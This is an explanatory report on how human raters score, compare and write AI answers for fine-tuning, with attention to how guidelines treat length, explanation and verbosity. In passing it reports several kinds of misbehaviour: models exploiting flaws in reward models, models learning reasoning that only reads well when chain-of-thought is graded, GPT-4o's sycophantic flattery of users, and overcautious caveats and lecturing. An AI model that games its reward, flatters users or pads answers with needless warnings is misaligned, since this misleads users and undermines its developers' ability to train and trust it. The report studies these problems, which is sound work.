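# How human raters judge AI answers beyond correctness, and what fine-tuned models learn from it

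## How human judgements enter fine-tuning

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of writing until it predicts well which word comes next. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it is given. It contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order on social services and a remark about the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms in two sentences, then stops.

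That further training is called fine-tuning (many researchers now say post-training), and a good part of it depends on paid human judgement. Companies hire raters, also called annotators or labellers, to write answers, score them and compare them. Raters follow a labelling guideline, which is a set of written instructions on what to reward, what to penalise and which consideration comes first. The number of raters varies a lot. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the model that set the pattern for later work. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA that drew on more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions.

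### Demonstrations, scores and comparisons

Raters produce three kinds of material. One is the demonstration, a prompt paired with an answer for the model to imitate. The rater works out as best they can what the prompt's author wanted and writes the reply a good assistant would give. Ouyang and colleagues assembled demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the raters.

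A score is a grade for a single answer. The InstructGPT raters scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction, made something up or was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

For a comparison, the rater reads two answers to the same prompt and judges which is better, and often by how much. Wang and colleagues gave their raters six options, from "much better" to "slightly better" in favor of either answer. Raters could not choose a tie, but they could separately mark that neither answer was valid. Three to five raters judged each pair independently, and each justified the choice in one or two sentences. OpenAI's team had earlier gathered comparisons more quickly by showing a rater four to nine answers at once and asking for a ranking. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine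 contains 36.

A single task can produce ratings, comparisons and demonstrations. The documentation of Scale AI, a company that supplies raters to AI developers, describes a task in which the rater rates each answer on several dimensions, such as instruction following, truthfulness and tone. The rater also picks the better answer, records how strongly they prefer it and writes a justification. The rater may then rewrite the preferred answer, and the rewrite can serve as a demonstration.

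### Where each kind of label goes

Developers use demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the rater's answer word by word. The objective is still to predict the next word, as in pretraining, but the text consists only of prompts and good replies. The model is trained to copy everything in the demonstration, including its length, layout and how much working it shows.

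Developers collect comparisons partly because good answers are slow and expensive to write. As Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the field for statisticians, people find it much easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to compose an ideal one. Developers usually use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes any prompt and answer and returns a single number. Training raises that number for answers that raters preferred and lowers it for answers that they passed over.

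The reward model then replaces the raters during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each cycle, the language model answers a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its supervised fine-tuned version, because a model optimized only for the score tends to exploit flaws in the reward model instead of writing better answers. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

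Scores and other labels on single answers can be used to evaluate finished models or to train a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues used their 1-to-7 scores for evaluation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI's technical report on its reasoning model, describes a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts whose answers were each labelled safe or unsafe.

Raters never see most of the answers that shape the final model. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model scored answers to those prompts by applying patterns it had learned from the raters' rankings. If the answers raters preferred tended to share a feature, such as a friendly opening or a numbered list, the reward model could learn to favor that feature whether or not any rater cared about it.

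According to Lambert, supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model one word-piece at a time towards a specific text, while RLHF works on whole answers. RLHF shows the model what a better answer looks like without prescribing one, and also supplies examples of what to avoid. He attributes to RLHF most of what people notice as a chatbot's manner, its warmth and formatting.

### Why correctness settles so few labels

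Raters do some fact-checking, but many prompts have no correct answer to check against. When OpenAI's raters sorted the customer prompts behind InstructGPT by use, open-ended writing made up 45.6 percent and brainstorming another 11.2 percent, while classification and question answering together came to about 18 percent. The paper's examples include a request for a story about a bear who goes to the beach and befriends a seal. A rater comparing two such stories can reject one that leaves out the seal. If both include it, the rater has to choose by pace, charm and length, and no reference text can settle that choice. These figures describe early users of a 2022 product, and the mix has surely changed since, but people still ask for stories, advice and rewriting.

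OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should act. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an OpenAI essay, argues that even when a model becomes more intelligent, somebody still has to choose how it should behave. What counts as helpful depends heavily on context, whereas mathematics has objective criteria of success.

Easy factual prompts are a less obvious case. A correct answer can be worded in many ways, and any competent model will produce one of them. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, notes that its information only goes up to a certain date, and advises checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer, which was correct, much longer and more cautious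 than the first. The preference label does not record which of these differences led to the choice. Separating the effect of correctness from the other two requires comparing answers that are all correct.

### A shirt at 15 percent off

A small arithmetic problem serves that purpose well. A shirt costs $80 and is reduced by 15 percent; what is the new price? Fifteen percent of 80 is 12, and 80 less 12 is 68. Here are four answers that a model might give. The bare answer is the number alone:

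> $68

The one-line answer adds the calculation:

> 15% of $80 is $12, so the new price is $80 − $12 = $68.

The six-step answer sets out the same arithmetic at a slower pace:

> 1. The original price of the shirt is $80.
> 2. The reduction is 15 percent.
> 3. As a decimal, 15 percent is 0.15.
> 4. Multiply the price by the decimal: 80 × 0.15 = 12.
> 5. Subtract the result from the price: 80 − 12 = 68.
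> 6. The new price is $68.

And the long answer wraps it in a good deal else:

> Great question! Working out a sale price is a handy everyday skill, so let's go through it together.
>
> **Understanding the discount**
>
> A 15 percent reduction means that the shop takes 15 percent off the original price and you pay the remaining 85 percent.
>
> **Calculating the new price**
>
> 15 percent of $80 is $12. Taking $12 away from $80 leaves $68.
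>
> **Final answer**
>
> The new price of the shirt is $68.
>
> I hope this helps! If you have other discounts to work out, or would like to add sales tax, just let me know.

All four answers are correct and contain no false statements, so a rater who has to rank them must use other qualities. The broadest is helpfulness, or how well an answer serves what the user wanted. Most guidelines treat it as an overall score that includes correctness. Verbosity is how long or detailed an answer is relative to what the prompt calls for, so word count does not measure it. Concision means saying everything the prompt calls for and no more. By that definition, the bare answer is concise for a shopper at the till but too short for a pupil whose teacher wants to see the working. The six-step answer may be about right for the pupil, though it would be tedious for the shopper.

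The rater is neither of these people and cannot tell from the prompt which of them wrote it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters had to infer a stranger's intention from the text of the prompt and could infer it wrongly. Misreading the user is one of many sources of disagreement about a story about a bear, but it is nearly the only source in the case of the shirt.

### Shown and hidden reasoning

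The four answers also differ in how much reasoning they show, and the bare answer shows none. Shown reasoning is the part of the answer that explains how the result came about, in steps that both the user and the rater read.

Since late 2024, many models have also produced another kind of reasoning. These reasoning models write out their working before they answer, sometimes for thousands of words, trying approaches and checking results. Products often hide this text or fold it behind a summary, so this report calls it hidden reasoning, even where users can open it. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a model that puts its working between one pair of tags and its answer after them. The reward for helpfulness is based only on the final summary, while the reward for harmlessness covers the whole output, including the working.

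A reasoning model could therefore calculate the shirt's price twice in its hidden text and then print "$68". A rater who sees only the answer would give it the same label as if the model had produced it immediately.

Before reasoning models, a written calculation helped the reader follow the result and helped the model reach it, since models get more problems right when they produce intermediate steps first. OpenAI's Model Spec used to advise models to show their work before answering hard problems that need calculation. OpenAI says its models now learn to do this through reinforcement learning. When a model can do the working out of sight, the main reason to include it in the answer is to help the reader, and in the example of the $80 shirt it may not help much.

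Raters usually leave hidden reasoning unscored. Developers also have a reason to keep automatic graders away from it, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning reads may learn to write reasoning that merely reads well. This separation can fail. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses a case in which OpenAI found that language models used as graders had accidentally scored hidden reasoning, commonly called chain of thought (CoT), during some of the training of its recent models.

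### What programs can check by 2026

The biggest change since InstructGPT is that raters no longer have to judge correctness where a program can check it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, software compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and uses the outcome as the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook of lessons from this kind of training, recommends such checks wherever a task allows them because they are inexpensive, consistent and harder to exploit than a reward model, but acknowledges that they mostly can't measure open-ended helpfulness.

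Checking the final answer does not ensure that a model's output is readable, as DeepSeek found with R1-Zero. It trained this model using only program-run rewards, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning inside its tags. R1-Zero became very good at competition mathematics, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese within a chain of reasoning. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples in a more conversational style and, for general prompts, brought back reward models. The helpfulness labels came from an earlier DeepSeek model rather than human raters. That model judged each pair of answers four times with the order shuffled, and the team kept the preferred and rejected answers at comparable lengths so that the reward model would not simply learn to favour long ones.

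A program that looks for the number 68 would give all four shirt answers the same reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) notes that a deterministic check simplifies the question of whether an outcome is right, but a developer may also want to reward style, consistency or the length of an answer, and the check does not determine how much each should count. Code can enforce some matters of form. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes automatic checks on length, keywords, formatting and counts. These work when the prompt states the requirement outright, as in "Answer in one sentence", but the shirt prompt states no such requirement.

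For open-ended work, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria, often specific to one prompt. A language model judges whether an answer meets each one. Plesner and colleagues study this method on medical, legal and financial questions. Models did the grading, and two people spot-checked 50 of the verdicts. Rubrics are attractive because open-ended work has no ground truth to check against and human labels for it are expensive, as Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. They contrast this with mathematics and code, where verifiable rewards have brought large gains. Their method trains a model without new human labels, although they still had people compare the creative writing it produced.

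A rubric still involves a judgement about presentation, made by the person or model that writes it. A rubric for the shirt question might give credit for the figure of $68, give further credit for a visible calculation, and deduct credit for anything beyond two sentences. The second and third criteria favour the one-line answer over the other three, and they reflect the writer's decision about what this user wanted.

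Companies also still pay people for the older kind of label. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data despite having the strongest models, and took this as a sign that such labels are still valuable. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in a passage that ConductAtlas reproduces, lists "preference selection" first among the tasks for which Anthropic engages workers through data platforms, ahead of safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

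## What labelling guidelines tell raters to reward

A labelling guideline usually contains definitions, one or more rating scales and a few worked examples. Few companies publish theirs. Most of the guidelines available to outsiders come from the appendices of research papers, a volunteer project that kept its rules public, and a leak in September 2026. Nearly all of them rank accuracy and usefulness high. They differ more on how raters should treat an answer that is accurate and useful but longer than necessary.

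### Early instructions at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. In the excerpt from the instructions that Ouyang and colleagues published, a helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps them with their task. For example, it uses clear language, addresses the question the user meant to ask even if they phrased it badly, and asks for clarification if the request is too confusing. It also doesn't ramble, run too long or repeat information from the question.

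OpenAI asked raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Its rule of thumb for difficult trade-offs was to choose the answer the rater would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help with the task. Raters need little training to apply this rule, but it leaves the choice of length to their own taste. One rater may prefer an answer that shows the working and another an answer that gives only the result, and both would be following the instructions.

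Anthropic gave its raters even less direction in its first large study of RLHF, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Bai and colleagues wanted to test a training method rather than define "helpful" and "harmless", so they mostly let raters interpret the words as they saw fit.

There is a decent case for this approach, because a definition written in advance may leave out something people value in an answer, and the model's eventual users will judge its answers without reading a guideline. The drawback, as the two answers about South Africa's president illustrated, is that the label doesn't record why the rater chose one answer over the other.

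### OpenAssistant's volunteers

The non-profit LAION ran OpenAssistant, a project in which volunteers wrote, labelled and ranked conversations for a public training dataset. LAION's *Guidelines* contain separate rules for writing, classifying and ranking replies, so they show how LAION treated length at each stage.

Volunteers who wrote replies had to be polite and friendly, explain specialised terms unless the user evidently knew them, and use lists, tables and paragraph breaks where these made a reply easier to read. LAION also told them to be brief and not overload the user, but to add related information that built on the request. These instructions conflict. If a user asked for the capital of Australia, one volunteer could write only "Canberra" and another could add that Australia chose it as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne, and the rule would not favour either reply.

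Other rules for writers made replies longer without mentioning length. If a user asked about a risky subject such as medicine, law or chemistry, the volunteer had to describe the dangers, explain that a language model can be wrong, and advise against acting without a professional's opinion. A reply about a painkiller dose would need several sentences of warning in addition to the dose itself. If a user asked for the assistant's opinion, the volunteer had to present at least two common viewpoints.

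LAION told volunteers to rank replies first on factual accuracy and helpfulness, and to place a reply that admitted ignorance below a correct reply and above an incorrect one. It also told them to penalise replies that lacked adequate caveats, were hard to read because of poor formatting, or contained superfluous details that obscured the requested information and made up a large part of the message. The rule on superfluous details is fairly lenient, because a correct reply with one pointless closing sentence would pass.

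LAION also prohibited volunteers from ranking replies by length in itself and asked them to find the one that best answered the query. The rule discourages raters from treating a long reply as thorough or a short one as efficient, as they might when hurried, but it gives them little else to judge by.

The labels for single replies included scales for quality, humour, creativity, politeness and violence, but none for length or amount of explanation. A volunteer who found a reply too long could express this only by lowering its quality score, which other complaints could also lower.

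### Five scales at NVIDIA

NVIDIA researchers trained models on OpenAssistant's data and found the answers largely helpful but sometimes inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or too long. In *HELPSTEER*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) try to separate these faults. They also criticise the wider practice of collecting preferences without asking what lies behind them, a "blackbox" approach they call intellectually unsatisfying and wasteful of data and computing power. They warn that a model trained on such preferences may learn to associate length with helpfulness and favour long, irrelevant answers.

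For its own dataset, HelpSteer, NVIDIA had raters score each answer separately on five scales from 0 to 4, rather than rank answers to the same prompt against each other. NVIDIA described every point on each scale, and the descriptions of 0 and 4 follow.

| Scale | A score of 0 | A score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Misses the essence of what the user wanted | Fits the spirit of the request completely |
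| Correctness | Wholly wrong or irrelevant, or leaves the task unattempted | Accurate, with no necessary detail missing |
| Coherence | Makes no sense | Clear and consistent throughout |
| Complexity | Uses language that a child can follow | Uses the technical language of an expert |
| Verbosity | As short as it can be | Particularly long, wordy or detailed for the prompt |

A higher score is better on the first three scales, but the complexity and verbosity scales only describe the answer, and neither end is good or bad. Neutral scores are more useful for what Wang and colleagues wanted to do, which was to train models whose level of detail a user could adjust. An executive and an engineer, for example, may need different amounts of detail in reply to similar questions.

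NVIDIA asked raters to score verbosity on a spectrum from crisp to lengthy, relative to what a user would expect in reply to the prompt. Under its guideline, answering a yes-or-no question with "yes" is succinct, while also restating the question as a statement and explaining why is verbose. Two answers of the same length can therefore receive different scores. Sixty words would be a long reply to "Is the museum open on Mondays?" but a very short one to a request for a history of the museum.

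The middle scores are less clear-cut. An answer scores 1 if it is fairly short but could still lose some words, 2 if it is long enough for a full reply and neither wordy nor especially concise, and 3 if it is fairly long but still some way from "fully detailed or rambling". The scale groups full detail with rambling, though most readers would regard them as quite different.

NVIDIA deliberately chose a verbosity score that doesn't distinguish padding from substance. In describing a score of 4, it told raters that an answer can be verbose because it is repetitive and incoherent or because it is full of rich and insightful detail. The distinction therefore has to come from the other scales. Repetition, for instance, should lower the coherence score, because NVIDIA's short definition of a coherent answer excludes redundant information. But the descriptions of the five coherence scores cover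 only contradictions, confusing wording and the flow of the argument. A rater who worked mainly from those descriptions could give full marks for coherence to an answer that made the same point twice.

Explanation has no scale of its own either. Leaving it out might lower the correctness score, since a 4 requires that no necessary detail is missing. Including it will usually raise the verbosity score. Its effect on helpfulness depends on whether the rater thinks the user wanted it. NVIDIA's yes-or-no example shows that the explained answer is more verbose, but not whether it is more helpful. Under these guidelines, a rater could give both answers a 4 for helpfulness while giving the explained answer a 4 for verbosity and the single word a 0.

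The raters also received five sample prompts, each with two or three answers and their scores. In the sample that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light from screens. The first answer copies only the passage's opening sentence. It scores 0 for helpfulness, 4 for coherence and 1 for verbosity. It scores 1 for correctness, although the copy is accurate, because correctness on this scale includes covering everything the user requested.

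The other two answers are proper two-sentence summaries. Both score 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for verbosity. One uses slightly more advanced language, so it scores 3 for complexity instead of 2, but this doesn't affect its helpfulness score. A rater would learn from this sample that brevity does not make up for an incomplete answer. They would learn less about how to judge excess, because all three answers are short and the user had specified the length.

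NVIDIA supplemented its written guidelines with training and reviews. About 200 raters in the United States worked on the project through Scale AI. They first passed assessments that included English proficiency, then took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers. Each set of scores went through at least two human reviews. These steps make it more likely that the raters applied the scales as NVIDIA intended. Because the raters were in the United States, the scores reflect American expectations of a helpful answer, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people elsewhere may have different ones.

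### A priority order and a tie-break

A year later, NVIDIA added comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Raters first scored two answers to a prompt on the same five scales, then recorded which they preferred. They could not choose a tie, and NVIDIA later kept the same preference options for HelpSteer3-Preference.

NVIDIA left out a tie option to discourage fence-sitting and make raters look closely at differences, even apparently minor ones. The researchers suspected that two answers could both deserve a 3 for helpfulness while one was still preferable. The results support this, since raters showed a consistent preference for one answer in 45.5 percent of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. But without a tie option, a rater who sees no important difference between two correct answers has to find a small one. Length and layout are the most visible differences,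 so instructions on how to weigh them matter more than they would on a scale that allows ties.

The ranking guidelines put instruction following first and correctness second, followed by formatting and clarity, so a rater should prefer an answer that does what the user requested over one that is merely well presented. Needless length counts against an answer, and if two answers are otherwise equally good, the rater should choose the shorter one. This tie-break is the most explicit instruction in favour of concision among those covered here.

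One of NVIDIA's own worked examples shows how little effect the tie-break may have in practice. It compares two answers about photosynthesis, and the longer one wins, partly because of its "additional facts". This doesn't contradict the rule, because the facts count as an improvement, so the two answers are no longer equal and the tie-break doesn't apply. But a rater now has to decide whether a given sentence is needless material, which the rule penalises, or the kind of extra material the example rewards. A sentence on the role of chlorophyll could be either, depending on whether the person asking is revising for an exam or settling an argument.

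The same problem arises in programming. NVIDIA's instructions for its 2025 dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, have raters check, among other things, whether code contains comments, which are notes that explain what the code does and that the computer ignores. Raters check for these explanations whether or not the user requested any. Comments are helpful in a long program that somebody else will have to maintain, but a comment that only restates what a one-line function does, such as adding two numbers, is useless.

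### OpenAI's Project Lily

The most recent instructions to become public are leaked guides from OpenAI. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media, draws on these guides, as well as internal messages, real ChatGPT prompts and the system that raters use to grade answers. OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors for the project to judge answers to ChatGPT users' messages, after software has tried to remove personal information.

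The rater reads the user's prompt, summarises what they think the user is asking ChatGPT to do, and then rates and critiques a set of answers. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, which retells the 404 Media investigation, gives the rating scale as one to seven, the range OpenAI had used for overall quality with InstructGPT.

The second stage is relevant to judging length. Like the InstructGPT raters, Lily raters have to infer what a stranger wanted. Writing the inference down makes them settle on one reading of the request before judging any answer, and it gives OpenAI a record to inspect. If a rater marks an answer down for being too detailed, a reviewer can check whether the rater thought the user wanted a quick fact or a lesson. Cox found that some prompts also came with a summary of the user's earlier conversations with the chatbot, which could include where the user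 lived and other personal context. Such a summary might show that the user is a schoolteacher or an accountant, which would help the rater decide how much explanation the answer needs. These summaries are also a large part of why the report raised privacy concerns.

One guide describes an excellent answer as one that understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, raters check answers for overuse of emojis, a patronising tone, flattery and "AI-speak", the stock phrasing that people associate with chatbots. ChatGPT may write that it found some information, but it must not claim a personal history, as in "as a chef, I like to", or shared experience, as in "I know what that's like".

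The instruction on flattery follows heavy criticism of OpenAI over the sycophancy of its GPT-4o model, which tended to flatter users and agree with them. Lawsuits allege that this contributed to several suicides. A rater who follows the Lily guides would mark down an answer that begins by praising the question, even if the rest is correct. International Business Times adds that raters are steering the chatbot towards more restrained and professional language. An answer can be both restrained and warm, but raters can easily reward too much of either, and the word "appropriately" leaves them to judge the balance.

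Lily also comes close to separating style from correctness. Tom's Hardware reports that Lily's raters do not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, and infers that at least one other team grades it. If that is right, OpenAI has separated two jobs that earlier guidelines combined. Most of a Lily rater's score would then reflect tone, clarity and how well the answer fits the request. A smooth answer with a subtle error could score highly at this stage, and OpenAI would depend on someone else to catch the mistake.

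One contractor, who found the work repetitive, told 404 Media that the guidelines change often and have sometimes contradicted each other. This is only one person's account, but a company that is correcting its chatbot's manner would have reason to revise its instructions often. If the account is accurate, two raters who disagree about an answer may have read different versions of the guidelines, and a dataset that combines several months of labels would reflect more than one standard.

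### Published goals for model behaviour

Companies also publish documents about how they want their models to behave, and these partly overlap with instructions to raters. When OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in 2024, it said it intended to use the document as guidance for researchers and raters, and that parts of it came from material it had already used for RLHF. But the document has a broader purpose. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes itself as one part of a strategy that also includes usage policies and safety protocols. By publishing it, OpenAI hopes to make its choices more transparent and to invite public discussion of them. The document contains no rating scale and does not specify how many points an overlong answer should lose.

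OpenAI wants answers to be thorough but efficient, and it gives reasons for both. Detailed answers are informative, and a user who requests a long piece of work should receive all of it. But redundant text wastes the user's time in waiting and reading, and it costs developers money because they pay for the text a model produces. These are good reasons, and they explain more than most rater guidelines do, but a rater can't tell from them whether a particular sentence is informative or redundant to the person who asked.

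Under the new constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should aim for what the user wants, interpreting a request neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means happy may well want several to choose from, so a single word would be too literal a reply. Someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want its argument rewritten. The constitution also counts needless caveats and unrequested lecturing among the faults of an overcautious assistant. OpenAssistant's rules, by contrast, required volunteers to add warnings on certain subjects and penalise replies without adequate ones.

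Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to produce training data, so the constitution can influence Claude without involving human raters. It is therefore evidence of what Anthropic wants, but only weak evidence of what the company's paid raters read before they compare two answers. Cox reports that Anthropic confirmed using human review to improve its models, but the instructions for that review are not public.

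### When an easy question deserves an explanation

If a user asks whether 91 is a prime number, "No" and "No, 91 is 7 × 13" are both correct. The longer answer takes about a second more to read, but it lets the user check the claim. It is also more verbose by HelpSteer's definition. None of these guidelines seems to have a rule that settles which answer is better.

The rules on length all require raters to judge whether part of an answer is excessive, which they can't do without knowing what the user needed. This is less of a problem for difficult questions, because most people who ask, for example, why a contract is invalid want reasons, and an answer without any is plainly incomplete. For an easy question, the bare answer may be complete, and the rater must again guess whether the user is more like the shopper or the pupil in the shirt example.

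NVIDIA's tie-break settles the prime number example only for a rater who doesn't care whether the answer includes an explanation. Under the rule, that rater should choose "No". Both answers are correct and follow the instruction, but a rater who values the factors will find the second answer clearer and prefer it, while one who thinks them unnecessary will prefer the first. Neither of these raters has a tie to break.

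A priority order ranks the criteria but doesn't give them weights. Ranking correctness above clarity is enough to decide between two answers when one is wrong. But if both are correct, and one is slightly clearer while the other is half as long, the rater has to decide whether the added clarity justifies the extra length. Two careful people could choose differently, which is one reason even trained raters agree only moderately on such choices.

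A stricter rule would often be wrong. If raters always preferred the unexplained answer to a yes-or-no question, the model would learn to give a bare "No" to a pupil trying to understand prime numbers, while always preferring the explanation would give a paragraph to someone checking a single fact. Leaving the decision to the rater at least allows for both users. Raters probably turn to the worked examples, which show what the company considered excessive. That would give a few examples a good deal of influence, and a guideline whose main example rewards additional facts could encourage longer answers even if its rules favour short ones.

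The way a developer records ratings also affects whether it can later change how much detail it rewards. If a HelpSteer rater gives an explained answer 4 for helpfulness and 3 for verbosity, a developer can still decide to train for less detail, because the two scores are separate. A comparison between that answer and one without an explanation records only that the rater preferred the explained one. NVIDIA's written justifications recover some of the missing information if the rater mentions the explanation as a reason.

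## How raters arrive at an overall judgement

A rater's overall score combines everything in the guideline, and anything else about the answer that pleased or annoyed the rater, into one number. Researchers can't observe this process directly, so they check whether different raters reach the same score, and compare the reasons raters give with the features that winning answers share.

### Agreement beyond chance

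The obvious way to measure agreement is to count how often two raters give an answer the same label, but the count is flattering when one label is common. Suppose two raters mark 100 answers as good or bad, and each calls 80 of them good. If they handed out those labels at random, they would still both say "good" about 64 answers and "bad" about 4, and so agree on 68. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

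> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the raters agreed on 84 of 100 answers and would have agreed on 68 by chance, kappa would be (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Quadratic weighting penalizes large disagreements more heavily by squaring the gap between two ratings. On a scale from 0 to 4, a 3 against a 4 gets a penalty of 1, while a 0 against a 4 gets a penalty of 16. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the total penalty to the total expected by chance.

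*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) measured agreement this way for NVIDIA's second set of scored answers. About 1,000 raters in the United States scored the answers through Scale AI. Each answer had at least three raters, compared with one in the first HelpSteer.

| Scale | First collection | After improvements | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
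| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

Raters agreed much more about helpfulness and correctness than about the other three scales. Part of the gap is statistical. Most answers were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, and when nearly every answer deserves the same score, chance agreement is high and a few mismatches are enough to make kappa low. Verbosity scores averaged 2.0, the middle of the scale, but they also varied less than helpfulness scores. Even so, a kappa of 0.548 for verbosity is modest, since raters only had to describe the answer.

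### What the filtering removed

The rise from the first column to the second may come from better instructions, from the removal of scores, or from both. NVIDIA clarified, for example, whether a coherence score should take earlier turns of the conversation into account, and how to score helpfulness when the prompt itself was unclear. It also discarded many scores. If the first three raters differed by more than two points on helpfulness, two more scored the answer, and NVIDIA kept only the three scores that were closest together. Scale AI removed the work of raters it considered untrusted or who consistently disagreed with others. For the last column, NVIDIA dropped the prompts on which the remaining raters differed by more than two points, about 10 percent of the samples. Altogether, the final dataset leaves out about half of all the annotations.

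If five raters score an answer 0, 1, 3, 4 and 4 for helpfulness, the dataset keeps the closest three scores, 3, 4 and 4. It then shows near-unanimous approval of an answer that two of the five raters thought almost useless. Selecting scores this way raises kappa even if the raters' judgement hasn't improved, and the published figures don't separate this effect from that of the clearer instructions.

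*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) had 33 raters on a graduate computer science course score answers to 720 prompts from the comparisons that Anthropic published with its first RLHF study. The instructions asked them to rate the quality of each answer from 1 to 5 and deliberately left quality undefined. Kappa was 0.48, and it rose to 0.70 when the researchers removed the answers on which two raters differed by three points or more, about a tenth of the total. NVIDIA's helpfulness figure rose from 0.465 to 0.706. The two projects used different answers and different scales, so the close match between the numbers may mean little, but discarding disagreements can produce a jump of that size without any change to the instructions.

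The final 0.791 therefore fairly describes the labels NVIDIA used for training, but not how far two trained raters would agree about a new answer. Their agreement would probably be closer to the figures in the first column, perhaps somewhat higher if the clarifications helped.

NVIDIA had a decent reason to filter. Contradictory labels can make it harder for a reward model to learn what earns a high score, and some of the discarded scores were surely careless. NVIDIA's researchers acknowledged that raters can also differ because of taste rather than misunderstanding, and chose the two-point threshold as a compromise. But the filter removes careful raters' unusual opinions along with careless scores, because it can't distinguish between them.

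The comparisons went through a similar process. HelpSteer2-Preference reports a raw kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three closest preferences and dropping pairs with a wide spread raises it to 0.843. Also dropping the 22 percent of pairs whose average preference rounds to zero raises it to 0.878. The average rounds to zero if, for instance, two raters think the first answer is slightly better and one thinks the second is slightly better.

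This last step may remove pairs of correct answers to easy questions especially often. NVIDIA's guidelines reserve "slightly better" for pairs that don't differ in correctness or instruction following, where the choice comes down to minor differences or personal preference. Raters comparing the one-line and six-step answers about the shirt would often use that label. Unless they preferred the same answer, the pair would be dropped, and the reward model's training data would not show that raters disagreed.

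### The same rater twice

Two people might disagree because they want different things, or because neither has a firm view, in which case each would sometimes give a different answer if asked again.

Dsouza and Kovatchev had raters judge the same material in two formats. The raters scored each answer separately and also chose between pairs of answers shown together. The researchers then converted the separate scores into preferences and compared the results. A rater reached the same verdict in both formats, including "no preference", 60 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. This kappa is only a little higher than the one between different raters using the same format, which was about 0.4.

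The change of format could explain some of this. The sets of prompts that caused strong disagreement in the two formats overlapped by only about a quarter. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few prompts are ambiguous under every condition, and that disagreement depends more on how the task is set up. I find this less convincing than their other results. Only two people judged each item, so one careless click could create a strong disagreement, and careless clicks wouldn't recur on the same items in the second format. Dsouza and Kovatchev also found no sign that comparisons are more reliable than separate scores, though many developers have assumed they are.

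*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether raters make the same choice twice when the format stays the same. The paper studies whether chatbots give better answers when they can draw on personal information from earlier conversations. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT themselves. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0 percent). They repeated 73.9 percent of the choices they had first called "much better" and 58.6 percent of those they had called "slightly better".

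Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the true repeat rate could plausibly be between about 57 and 79 percent, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be luck. The changed choices also include moves to "about the same," which are milder than switching sides. Still, about a third of the choices failed to repeat even though participants were judging answers to their own questions and didn't have to guess what a stranger wanted. The researchers had also selected pairs with substantial differences, so choices between two correct answers that differ only in layout might repeat even less often.

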